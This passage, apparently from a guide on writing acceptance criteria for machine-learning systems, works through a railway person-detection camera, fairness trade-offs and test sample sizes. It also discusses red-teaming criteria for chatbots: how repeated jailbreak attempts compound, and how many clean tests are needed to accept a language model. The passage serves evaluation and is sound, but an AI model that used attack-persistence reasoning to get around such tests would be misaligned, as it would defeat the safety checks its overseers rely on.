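The railway can instead derive the camera's threshold from the harm it tolerates. Suppose the line has 200 encounters a year, and the railway tolerates at most two late or missed detections among them. The maximum failure rate is then 2 / 200 = 1%, which gives the 99% in the criterion.

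A second sensor can relax this limit. Suppose a laser scanner watches the same track and independently catches half of the people the camera misses. A camera that misses 2% would miss four people a year, the scanner would catch two of them, and two would remain. The railway could then allow the camera 2%. But if both sensors fail in the same fog, the scanner catches none of the camera's misses, and the limit stays at 1%. In general:

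camera's limit = limit for the whole system / share of the camera's misses that the scanner also misses

If the scanner caught a quarter of the camera's misses, the limit on the camera's miss rate would be 1% / 0.75, or about 1.3%. The supplier therefore has to show how the scanner performs in the encounters where the camera failed. A good overall score for the scanner is not enough, because it may come from detecting people the camera would also have found.

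A system that misses exactly 1% will miss two people a year on average, but in about one year in three it will by chance miss three or more, exceeding the "at most two" limit. If the railway wants that to happen in no more than one year in 20, the miss rate must be no higher than about 0.4%.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through such a derivation for an aircraft. The system watches for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew when it approaches one. The derivation has four steps:

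1. **Rate the harm.** The pilots look for the signs too, so an earlier safety assessment had rated a lost or faulty warning as minor. For minor failures, aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **Divide the risk among the parts.** A fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to a hazard, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. The assessment halves this because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average. That leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.
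3. **Go from signs to images.** The system has 12 images in which to find a sign, and it reports the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore fails when it misses the sign in seven or more.
4. **Solve for the single image.** If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. It reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which means a recall of at least 90% per image.

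At a miss rate of 10% per image, the formula gives a failure rate of about one in 20,000, so a fairly ordinary image model seems to meet the target easily. This result depends heavily on the misses being independent. Successive images from a moving camera look alike, and a sign that is hard to see in one is likely to be hard to see in the next. In the extreme case, where the model misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, a model with 90% recall misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target rate.

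Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic, related images. This argument holds only if the tests also measure missed signs directly, as another of Pai's requirements implies. The per-image figure is probably most useful as a target for the model's developers. Acceptance should depend on results for whole signs, just as the railway's criterion counts whole encounters.

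The figure also depends on the rule for combining images. Pai's calculation would allow the model to miss up to about 18% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 9% if seven were needed. Requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely. The derivation leaves out false warnings, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

Of the four sources, this one gives the clearest reason for the threshold, and it accounts for other safeguards, such as the pilots. But it needs estimates of how often people are on the track and how the sensors fail together, and somebody still has to choose the figure of two misses a year.

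The 99% threshold can also lead the railway to reject a system that would save lives. A camera with 97% recall would fail in six of 200 encounters, three times the limit of two. If drivers stopped in time in only 28% of the same encounters, they would fail in 144. The 28% comes from different data, so the real gap may be smaller, but refusing such a camera as a driver's aid is hard to justify. The railway could accept it in that role and still require 99% for driverless trains. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine, where a system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups has to perform better than one that supports a general practitioner.

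### The relative cost of the two kinds of error

All three approaches so far have concentrated on missed people. For each image, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises the alarm when the score reaches a set value, the decision threshold. A supplier can almost always miss fewer people by lowering this threshold and accepting more false alarms. The acceptance threshold is the pass mark for the test results, so changing it affects whether the system passes but not how it behaves.

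Take the 10,000 test images from the earlier example, of which 500 show a person. The same model could give these results at three settings:

| Decision threshold | Missed people | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 20 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 95 | 96% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 400 | 99% | 4.2% |

If the acceptance threshold were 99% recall on these images, with no limit on false alarms, the supplier could pass just by lowering the decision threshold to 0.3. The model would be no better, and the railway would get four times as many false alarms as at 0.5. The companion criterion on needless stops prevents this if the supplier fixes the decision threshold before the acceptance test and delivers the system with that setting.

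Comparing the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm can help choose the setting. On the test set, moving from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents 15 misses and adds 305 false alarms, so the lower setting is better if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. People are much rarer in service, appearing in perhaps one image in 10,000. At that rate, the lower setting would prevent three misses in a million images and add about 32,000 false alarms, or some 10,700 for each miss prevented. (There would be fewer needless stops than false alarms, since one stop can cover many images.) A setting chosen using the test-set ratio can therefore be wrong for the line in service.

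Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss multiplying one type of error by a factor that expresses its relative importance. They object that the factor is itself a moral assumption, because it implies that a patient's death can be measured on the same scale as the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. The objection is fair, but anyone who sets the decision threshold at 0.5 without stating a factor has still accepted 15 more misses in exchange for 305 fewer false alarms. Stating the factor at least lets others challenge it.

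A single ratio is also crude because some misses matter more than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation: Not all misses are alike* describes three experiments in which people rated a simulated system that sometimes failed to highlight people near railway tracks. The researchers varied, among other things, how plausible the mistakes were and how many images they affected.

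Minimising cost also isn't enough to decide whether to accept a model, because even a model not worth buying has a setting that minimises its total cost. To get an acceptance threshold, the railway would have to compare that minimum with something else, such as the cost of running the line without the camera.

### Who should choose the number

Each of these methods requires a decision that test results cannot settle: which driver to match, how wide a margin to allow, how many missed people to tolerate, or how many needless stops to accept to prevent one miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the acceptance threshold is a value judgement, because it sets how much harm is tolerable. What the threshold means also depends on earlier choices about which measures to use, how to balance them, and which data to measure them on.

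The choice of test data alone can change whether a system passes. Suppose the threshold is 99% recall, and the camera system detects 99.8% of people by day and 95% at night. If a tenth of the test encounters take place at night, its overall recall is 99.3% and it passes. If half do, its recall is 97.4% and it fails. Whoever chooses the mix of encounters in effect decides how much weight to give a person on the track at night. The choice of measure matters just as much, as the earlier comparison of frames with encounters showed.

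Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues base their conclusion on an analysis of one application, skin cancer detection, and the EU's AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They offer no procedure for choosing a threshold. They expect the technical standards now being prepared to leave the hard choices to the companies providing the systems, and they call for documentation, deliberation and openness to disagreement. These practices would make a bad threshold easier to spot, but a company could still document one thoroughly and use it.

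If the threshold is a value judgement, experts have no special claim to set it alone. An engineer can calculate that 99% means two late or missed detections a year, but is no better placed than a track worker to judge whether two is acceptable, and the track worker bears more of the risk. The British government has partly accepted this argument for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport tells respondents to its consultation, "You do not need technical expertise", and it commissioned six public workshops on the safety standard.

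The workshops also show the limits of asking the public. Participants gave moderate support to "careful and competent", but often found the phrase ambiguous, and were more accepting once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, seldom statistics or outcomes, so it would make little sense to ask such a group to choose between 98% and 99%. An open invitation also doesn't ensure that the people at risk reply. Of the 80 responses to the earlier call for evidence, 65 came from organisations, including seven developers or manufacturers but no disability group.

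The Department for Transport argues against setting a standard above the careful and competent driver, because a higher standard has no agreed definition and would delay vehicles that the department expects to make roads safer. This concern is reasonable, but acting on it also means weighing one group's risk against another's benefit, and respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about it.

A sensible approach for the railway is for engineers to work out what each option would mean in a year of service, and for others to choose. One option might lead to two missed people and 12 needless emergency stops a year, and another to one missed person and 40 needless stops. Drivers, track workers, passengers and people who live near the line can discuss these options. The railway's management then decides, subject to the safety regulator, and records the options it rejected and why. The supplier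 should say what is technically achievable but should not choose the threshold, since it gains from a low one.

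## Writing criteria for robustness, fairness, transparency and human control

A camera system that meets the 99% threshold could still fail whenever dirt gets on the lens, miss children more often than adults, or leave the driver unable to override it. The railway therefore also needs criteria for robustness, fairness and human control. "The system must be trustworthy" is not a sufficient criterion. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) removed trustworthiness from its list of testable qualities because it is a composite of several others. Each of those needs its own criterion.

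### What the standards supply

A common starting list is ISO/IEC's standard 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), which extends a general list of software qualities. It redefines functional correctness to allow for errors and adds six qualities:

- **Robustness:** the system stays correct when conditions get worse.
- **Functional adaptability:** it adjusts to changes in its surroundings after delivery.
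- **Transparency:** the people concerned receive appropriate information about it.
- **User controllability:** somebody can intervene in its operation in time.
- **Intervenability:** an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- **Societal and ethical risk mitigation:** this includes fairness, privacy and accountability.

A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is being prepared, which adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. Voting on the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, closed in March 2026, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, already lists a final draft.

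These definitions are too broad to serve as criteria. The draft defines robustness as staying correct "under any circumstances", which no test could establish. The companion guidance on evaluation, published by ISO/IEC (2024) as TS 25058, deliberately sets no thresholds because they depend on the system. ISTQB's syllabus does give numbers, in a table with at least one example criterion for every quality. Three of them show how much can still be missing:

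- A security alert system must respond within a second while its central database is out of reach for 30 seconds. This names the disturbance and its severity, but it measures only speed. A system that responded quickly and wrongly would pass, although ISTQB itself describes robustness as maintaining correctness.
- A prison sentencing system must "not discriminate between racial groups based on the specified fairness metric". The metric is the hard part, and the example leaves it blank, along with the size of gap that would count as discrimination.
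- A chatbot must pass an internal red-teaming assessment, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, "with a score of 95% or higher". The example names three subjects (violence, self-harm and hate speech) but not who attacks, how hard they try, what the score counts or how bad the remaining 5% may be.

The last gap matters most, because an attacker can try again. If a chatbot refuses 95% of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten of them has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A rewritten criterion might keep the 95% but count targets instead of attempts. The numbers are illustrative:

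| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of targets that testers fail to reach |
| Unit counted | One target: a prohibited output described in writing beforehand, with up to ten conversations to obtain it |
| Conditions of use | The version for delivery, in English and Spanish, attacked by people who did not build it and who have an ordinary user's access |
| Threshold | At least 95% in each of the three subjects; no success on any target marked severe, such as instructions for self-harm |
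| Confidence | The results must support the 95% with 95% confidence in each subject |
| Coverage | At least 150 targets per subject, half in each language |
| Consequence of failing | No release; a corrected version faces new targets |

A chatbot that refused every request would pass this criterion, so the criterion needs to be paired with a second one. For example, the second could require the chatbot to give a useful answer to at least 95% of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as how to help a friend who self-harms.

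### Robustness as a permitted drop in performance

"Under any circumstances" becomes testable once the parties list the circumstances. For each disturbance, the criterion states how severe it is and how far performance may fall. The railway's list might begin like this:

| Disturbance | Severity | Largest permitted drop in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 10% of the lens covered | 1 percentage point |
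| Low sun | Within 10 degrees of the camera's line of sight | 2 points |
| Lost video | One frame in five missing, at random | 0.5 points |

The severity must be measurable, such as dirt covering 10% of the lens, because people could argue after the test about what counts as "heavy dirt". As with a non-inferiority margin, the whole confidence interval for the true drop in performance must lie within the permitted limit. For dirt and lost video, testers can play the same recorded encounters with and without the disturbance, so that only the disturbance differs. They should check that artificial dirt affects the camera as real dirt does. Low sun is harder to add convincingly to a recording and probably requires staged encounters.

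As with the altered images earlier, a limit on the drop is not enough, so the railway adds a floor, such as 97% recall under every listed disturbance. This floor is compatible with the 99% threshold for overall recall. A camera that finds 99.3% of people with a clean lens and 98.3% with a dirty one still has an overall recall of about 99.2% if the lens is dirty in a twentieth of encounters. The limits should apply to each disturbance separately, because an average would let a supplier offset a failure in low sun with results from several harmless disturbances.

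ISO/IEC's guidance also recommends finding the system's breaking points. For the camera, testers would cover 10%, 20% and then 30% of the lens with dirt until recall fell below the floor. If that happened at 25%, the railway could require a fault message before dirt covered 20% of the lens. In a similar ISTQB example, a farm control system alerts the farmer when its sensor's visual performance degrades by more than 30%, and shuts down if the loss exceeds 50% and nobody responds. This criterion would need a definition of "visual performance", but it does specify what happens when the system can no longer work properly.

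### Why equal test scores do not imply equal robustness

A supplier's new model needs robustness tests even if it scores as well as the last one on the ordinary test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models with equal scores on ordinary test data can behave very differently in service. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights. Developers who train the same design on the same data with different seeds get different models. The paper calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores. It compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

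In the railway's training images, for example, nearly everyone's head and legs might be visible. One model could rely on heads and another on legs, and both would find 99% of the people in similar test images. Where tall grass hides people's legs, only the model that relies on heads would still work.

Underspecified training produces models that disagree with one another on stress tests, which are tests designed to probe one particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues used this to detect underspecification, training models that differed only in arbitrary choices and comparing their results. They found such disagreement in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A flaw in the data is a different problem. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Any model that scored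 as well as possible on those images would use the ink, so retraining with a new random seed would not help.

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test, each of which corresponds to a way of writing a criterion. Testers can compare results between parts of the test set (recall by day and by night), measure performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way (images taken through a dirty lens), or change single inputs and compare the outputs, as with metamorphic relations. They also suggest that selecting for the desired behaviour need not reduce ordinary performance. A supplier who says that robustness necessarily lowers recall should therefore have to provide evidence.

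Later work suggests that picking a good seed is a less reliable way to avoid the problem than it seemed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size alters the model's answer for an input. For models that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For models trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. If a supplier trains 20 versions of the camera model and submits the one that handles dirt best, some of its advantage may be luck, so the railway needs to test it on encounters that weren't used to choose it.

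*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines comparisons between medical imaging models. It adds the variation between seeds to the usual sampling error and shows through simulations that a claim of superiority then needs stronger evidence. This matters most when a railway compares prototypes that suppliers will retrain before delivery. If a model is delivered exactly as tested, its seed is already fixed, and the test measures that model's own performance.

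### Fairness

The simplest fairness criterion, forbidding the system to use race or sex as an input, is easy to check but achieves little. Deep models that predict reoffending, for example, can infer race from a person's neighbourhood and address (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, National Physical Laboratory, UK). A useful criterion has to compare results between groups, and there are several ways to do so.

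One fairness criterion requires equal miss rates across groups, where the miss rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses (one minus recall). Another requires equal precision, so that an alarm is equally likely to be right whichever group the person belongs to. These criteria can conflict when the condition being detected is more common in one group than in the other.

Take a tool that flags patients for a further examination. Half of the older patients have the disease, and a fifth of the younger ones. The hospital asks for a miss rate of 0.2 and a precision of 0.8 in both groups. Per 1,000 patients in each group, this requires:

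| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (miss rate 0.2) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (precision 0.8) | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |

In general, if p is the share of the group that has the disease:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

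A healthy older patient is therefore four times as likely as a healthy younger one to face a needless examination. If the hospital also wanted equal false-positive rates, no imperfect tool could meet all three criteria. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision support, cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that such criteria are incompatible when groups differ in how common the condition is.

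Even the first two demands may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the tool distinguishes sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, and that at a miss rate of 0.2 it wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. Among the younger patients, that gives 160 false alarms and 160 correct ones, a precision of 0.5. Raising the decision threshold for younger patients would improve precision but cause the tool to miss more of those who are ill. To meet both demands, the tool would have to distinguish sick from healthy much better among younger patients than among older ones.

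So the parties have to choose, and they should base the choice on who suffers from which error. Equal miss rates make sense if a missed disease is the main harm, but equal false-positive rates protect healthy patients better if the examination is itself dangerous. For the railway, equal miss rates are the easy choice, because a false alarm on an empty track does not belong to any group, so precision for children or wheelchair users has no clear meaning. Its criterion could require, with 95% confidence, that the miss rates for children, wheelchair users and people with dark skin each be at most one percentage point above the rate for everyone else. Testing this takes enough encounters in each group, not only in total. This criterion needs a floor too, say 98% recall for every group, because a supplier could otherwise close the gap by making the system worse for everyone else.

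The record of the chosen fairness measure should state the measure, the groups compared, the permitted gap between them, the reason for the choice, and who made it. It should also give the results on the rejected measures. Otherwise a supplier can try several measures after the test and report the most flattering one.

Whether a model passes a fairness criterion can depend solely on how the groups are defined. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested one model on invented patient records and compared its AUC between groups. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The gap between racial groups was 0.031, within their limit of 0.05. When they considered race, sex, age and insurance together, the gap was 0.059, which exceeds the limit. The larger figure is the gap between patients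 aged 75 or older and patients whose race is recorded as "other", and one person can belong to both groups. The framework's own definition calls for comparisons within a single attribute.

Each of these measures also depends on the label being right. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used American risk score that steered Black patients away from extra care. The score predicted health care spending, which was low for people with poor access to care. Checking its errors against spending would have missed the bias, because the label itself was biased.

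### Transparency and human control

Some of what people want from transparency and control can be counted or timed. For transparency, the railway can list the items the supplier must hand over: the conditions of use, recall under each condition, the known weaknesses, the origin of the training data, and the model version. A good ISTQB example requires the system to return the identifier of the model in use and a link to its documentation. Another ISTQB example, which requires "sufficient information" about a third-party model, is testable only if the company standard it refers to lists the items.

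For control, ISO/IEC's guidance suggests four things to check in each control function:

- **Correctness:** the system obeys a correct instruction and does not react to an incorrect one.
- **Duration:** the time that the whole process takes and, in risky settings, the time for each important part, such as the transfer of control.
- **Reliability:** the function still works when testers deliberately introduce faults.
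- **Number of operations:** the steps that a person has to carry out.

A criterion for the camera system might require that one press of a button cancels automatic braking within 0.3 seconds in each of 200 trials, including 50 with a frozen screen or a disconnected camera.

The time allowed for human intervention must depend on the hazard. In ISTQB's power grid example, an engineer has 30 seconds to veto a critical action before the system carries it out. A train at 80 km/h covers about 670 metres in that time, which is more than the distance at which a person first becomes visible to the camera. On the railway, there are nine seconds between that first view and the last moment to brake, and detection takes some of that time.

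The starting point of a time limit also matters. Another of ISTQB's examples requires a production line to stop within half a second "after a shutdown is initiated". This measures how fast the machinery responds, but the person who has to notice the danger and decide to act may take longer. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 also allows the controller to be "another external agent", so a buyer who wants human control has to write "human" into the criterion.

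Only a study with users can show whether people notice, understand and act in time. The railway could put drivers in a simulator for a full shift, let the camera fail once without warning, and require that at least 90% of them notice within ten seconds. The camera should fail only once because frequent failures would keep the drivers unrealistically alert. To test transparency, the railway could have drivers read the instructions and then answer questions such as whether the system works in tunnels. ISO/IEC's guidance recommends a diverse group of users for judging how easily people learn a system, because technical experience affects the result. The same reasoning applies here, so the engineers who built the system would be a poor sample.

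Acceptance criteria are hardest to write for explanations. Adel and colleagues note that one clinician can find an explanation sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable. Letting software grade the explanations would avoid this disagreement, but the grading criterion can still be unclear. In an ISTQB example for a nuclear plant's control system, an explainability tool must map all relationships between inputs and outputs with an average accuracy of at least 99.9%. The example does not define "relationship" or say how to measure the accuracy of a mapping. If accuracy means predicting the system's output, and the correct output is "no action" 99.9% of the time, a tool that always predicted "no action" would pass without explaining anything.

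RISED defines its score more clearly. For each patient, the SHAP software estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. The score is the share of patients whose most important input is also among the three most important overall, and the default threshold is 80%. Bellibatlu and colleagues state that this measures whether the explanations agree with one another, not whether they are faithful to how the model decides. A skin cancer model that relied on ink marks for every patient could score 100%, while one that correctly used different evidence for different patients might fail. Better evidence would come from a study of whether clinicians who see the explanation catch more of the model's mistakes than those who don't.

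### A ready-made set of thresholds

RISED is one of the few frameworks that put a number on nearly everything. Bellibatlu and colleagues built it in response to cases such as an American hospital model for predicting sepsis, which had passed internal benchmarks. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. The framework has ten sub-criteria under five headings:

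| Heading | Default thresholds | Stated basis of the first threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Equivalent ways of recording a patient's data flip fewer than 5% of decisions on average; the ranking of patients stays almost the same (correlation above 0.95) | A common tolerance for decision errors |
| Inclusivity | AUC differs by at most 0.05 between groups; predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.10 in each group | The "spirit" of the US medical regulator's expectations, and defaults in fairness software |
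| Sensitivity | Moving the decision threshold flips at most 10% of decisions; at most 15% of patients score within 0.05 of it | More than 10% counts as a substantial change |
| Equity | Scores correlate with medical need at 0.70 or more; no group's average score is more than 0.10 from its average need | The conventional meaning of a "strong" correlation |
| Deployability | Results for a batch of patients within half a second; explanation score of at least 80% | The refresh time of an interactive tool |

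A sub-criterion with a confidence interval passes if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold, fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and is otherwise inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict helps a buyer tell a bad system from a test that was too small. Equity is only a diagnostic and cannot block a system, because the result depends on how one measures need. For one set of hospital records, the correlation was 0.15 with one measure and 0.76 with another.

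Bellibatlu and colleagues trained a standard model on each of seven datasets, one of them invented, with these results:

| Dataset | AUC | Decisions flipped by equivalent data | AUC gap between groups | Most decisions flipped by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 0.96 | 6.4%, fail | 0.06, inconclusive | 20%, fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 0.87 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.12, inconclusive | 34%, fail |
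| Diabetes, 130 hospitals | 0.64 | 0.04%, pass | 0.26, fail | 49%, fail |
| Health survey 2024, heart disease | 0.84 | 1.1%, pass | 0.33, fail | 23%, fail |
| Health survey 2023, diabetes | 0.84 | 1.7%, pass | 0.18, fail | 33%, fail |
| Examination survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 0.96 | 2.7%, pass | 0.08, inconclusive | 10%, inconclusive |
| Telephone survey 2024, heart disease | 0.77 | 3.6%, pass | 0.23, fail | 64%, fail |

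None of the seven passed either the test of the gap between groups or the test of moving the threshold. On the invented patients, two other types of model flipped only 2.7% and 1.9% of decisions, and so would have passed the reliability test. Their AUC was almost the same as that of the first type, so a good overall score can't replace the separate tests.

The failures on moving the decision threshold are less alarming than they look, because RISED by default moves it from 0.5 to every value between 0.1 and 0.9, which few hospitals would do. On the invented patients, moving it by 0.05 in either direction flipped at most 2% of decisions. A model that correctly gives middling probabilities for a hard-to-predict disease will fail this test, while a useless model that gives every patient a score of 0.05 will pass it. The useless model would also show no flips from equivalent data and no gap between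 groups, since it would rank patients equally badly in every group. RISED sets no minimum for overall performance, so it needs an ordinary performance criterion beside it.

The reliability result depends on which changes the tester includes. On the invented patients, the 6.4% average covers four changes, ranging from random noise, which flipped about 10% of decisions, to a small rescaling of age, which flipped 2.5%. Adding four more changes as mild as the rescaling would lower the same model's average to about 4.5%, below the threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the figure depends on the set of changes as well as the model.

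RISED also describes its default thresholds as starting values that users should recalibrate, and nobody has yet checked them against patient outcomes in hospitals that use such models. A buyer can sensibly use RISED's headings and its three verdicts, but the thresholds need to be justified in terms of harm, like any others, and not on the grounds that 5% is common.

### Which qualities practitioners find hardest to test

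Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025, asking them to rate 30 qualities of machine learning components by importance and by difficulty of testing. The practitioners rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest to test, followed by resilience to technical problems, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. The easiest were use of computing resources, retrainability, ease of monitoring, reproducibility and response time. Broadly, qualities that depend on people or on an opponent were rated harder to test than those testers can time or count.

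Difficulty may also affect what people test. Explainability was among the five qualities rated least important, and opinions were most divided on qualities related to responsible AI, such as fairness. When the researchers asked which properties people test or should test, accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than anything else. Lewis and colleagues suggest that testing the ethical qualities may not seem worth the effort, or that people assume someone else handles them. The sample was small and recruited by invitation from three types of organisation, and participants reported their impressions of difficulty, not time or cost.

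Lewis and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes qualities of a whole system with qualities of the learned component inside it, although different companies often build the two. The company that trains the camera model can measure how far recall drops when the lens is dirty, but it can't test whether a driver takes over in time, because that depends on the cab, the alarm and the brakes. Each criterion should therefore state which party must meet it. For the railway, the permitted drops in recall belong in the contract for the model, and the takeover times in the contract for the complete system.

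## How much test evidence a threshold needs

The railway requires a timely alarm in at least 99% of encounters, and the test results must support that figure with 95% confidence, so a measured recall above 99% is not enough on its own. Suppose the camera system raises the alarm in time in 199 of 200 test encounters, a recall of 99.5%. A system that actually fails to raise a timely alarm in 1.5% of encounters, when the railway allows only 1%, would do at least that well in about one such test in five.

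### The zero-failure rule

The simplest way to limit this risk is to accept the system only if it misses nobody in a large enough test. If the true miss rate is p, and the encounters are independent (the result of one gives no information about the next), the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The railway wants any system that misses more than 1% of people to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so:

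(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A good approximation is 3 / p, known as the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The line has about 200 encounters a year, so collecting 299 natural ones would take 18 months, and collecting 2,995 would take 15 years. The railway will have to stage most encounters or replay recorded ones, and the result holds only for the mix of conditions tested.

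A plan can also allow some misses, but it then needs enough encounters that a system with a miss rate at the 1% limit would pass at most 5% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the requirement from 299 encounters to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

The companion criterion, at most one needless emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres, works similarly. If needless stops occur at random at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of none in x × 10,000 kilometres is e⁻ˣ, which falls to 5% when x is about 3. The system must therefore run for about 30,000 kilometres without a needless stop, or about 47,000 kilometres with only one.

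### False rejection

The 299-encounter test protects the railway but often fails good systems. One that misses 0.5% of people, half the permitted rate, has a 0.995²⁹⁹ chance of passing, or about 22%. To pass 95% of the time, a system could miss only about one person in 5,800. Larger tests that allow some misses are fairer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
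|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 5% | 82% | almost 100% |

A test plan should therefore state two risks. The false-acceptance risk is the chance that a system just over the limit passes. The false-rejection risk is the chance that a system better than the limit by a stated amount fails. The railway might write: "A system that misses more than 1% passes at most 5% of the time, and one that misses 0.5% passes at least 80% of the time." Statisticians call the 80% figure the test's power. Satisfying both conditions takes 1,941 encounters, more than six times the zero-failure number. If the supplier is confident that its system misses only 0.1%, 473 encounters are enough.

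False rejection is also the railway's problem, because rejecting a good system leaves the line with whatever protection it had before.

### From the cost of errors to a number of tests

With a 5% false-acceptance risk, many more than 5% of accepted systems can be bad. Suppose 100 systems take the 299-encounter test, of which 80 miss slightly more than 1% of people and 20 miss 0.5%. About four of the bad systems and four or five of the good ones would pass, so nearly half of those that passed would be bad.

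Kaur's method takes this into account, along with the cost of a wrong decision. It concerns red-team evaluations of language models, but the arithmetic also fits the railway:

1. Choose an unacceptable failure rate p and an acceptable one. Kaur mostly uses half of p.
2. State the odds, before the test, that the system is unacceptable.
3. Multiply these odds by [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ after n tests without a failure. This factor compares how likely an unacceptable system and an acceptable one are to produce a clean result.
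4. Accept the system if the new odds are at most 1 / L, where L is the cost of accepting an unacceptable system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one.

If the two possibilities start out equally likely, and a wrong acceptance is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, the factor in step 3 must fall to 1/100. Kaur calculates how many clean tests this takes:

| Unacceptable failure rate | Tests needed without a failure |
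|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that 100,000 tests is the most anybody could practically run. At this cost ratio, that many tests is enough only if the unacceptable rate is about one in 11,000 or higher. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, so existing practice falls short at much higher rates. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test suites.

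The number of tests depends less on the cost ratio than on how rare the failure is. Making a wrong acceptance 1,000 times as costly as a delay, instead of 100 times, raises the number of tests in the first row from 915 to 1,372. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten.

The parties can dispute the other inputs. If the supplier persuades the railway to start with odds of four to one that the system is acceptable, 915 falls to 639. If the parties define an acceptable system as one that misses 0.1%, it falls to 509. The railway should fix these inputs before the test, and may find them harder to defend than a conventional 5%. The calculation is still useful because the parties must state how much worse they consider one error than the other.

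Testers can run fewer tests if each one is more revealing. Kaur describes an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three divide them by more than the factor of 100. The percentages are invented, and to estimate real ones, testers would have to run the campaign against models they already know to be safe or unsafe. A railway could similarly run its hardest encounters on older camera systems with known weaknesses. If those systems pass too, a pass by the new system is little evidence that it is safe.

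Comparing two systems takes more evidence than checking one against a limit. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 tests of each system. So 520 tests without a failure can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% but still be too few to show that a new version is better than the old one.

### Exact bounds and the bootstrap

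After the test, the railway needs to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses, or fewer, would occur just 5% of the time. For one miss in 200 encounters, the bound is 2.35%, so a measured recall of 99.5% supports only the claim that recall is at least 97.65%. For no misses in 299 encounters, the bound is just under 1%. For no failures in 520 tests, it is 0.57%.

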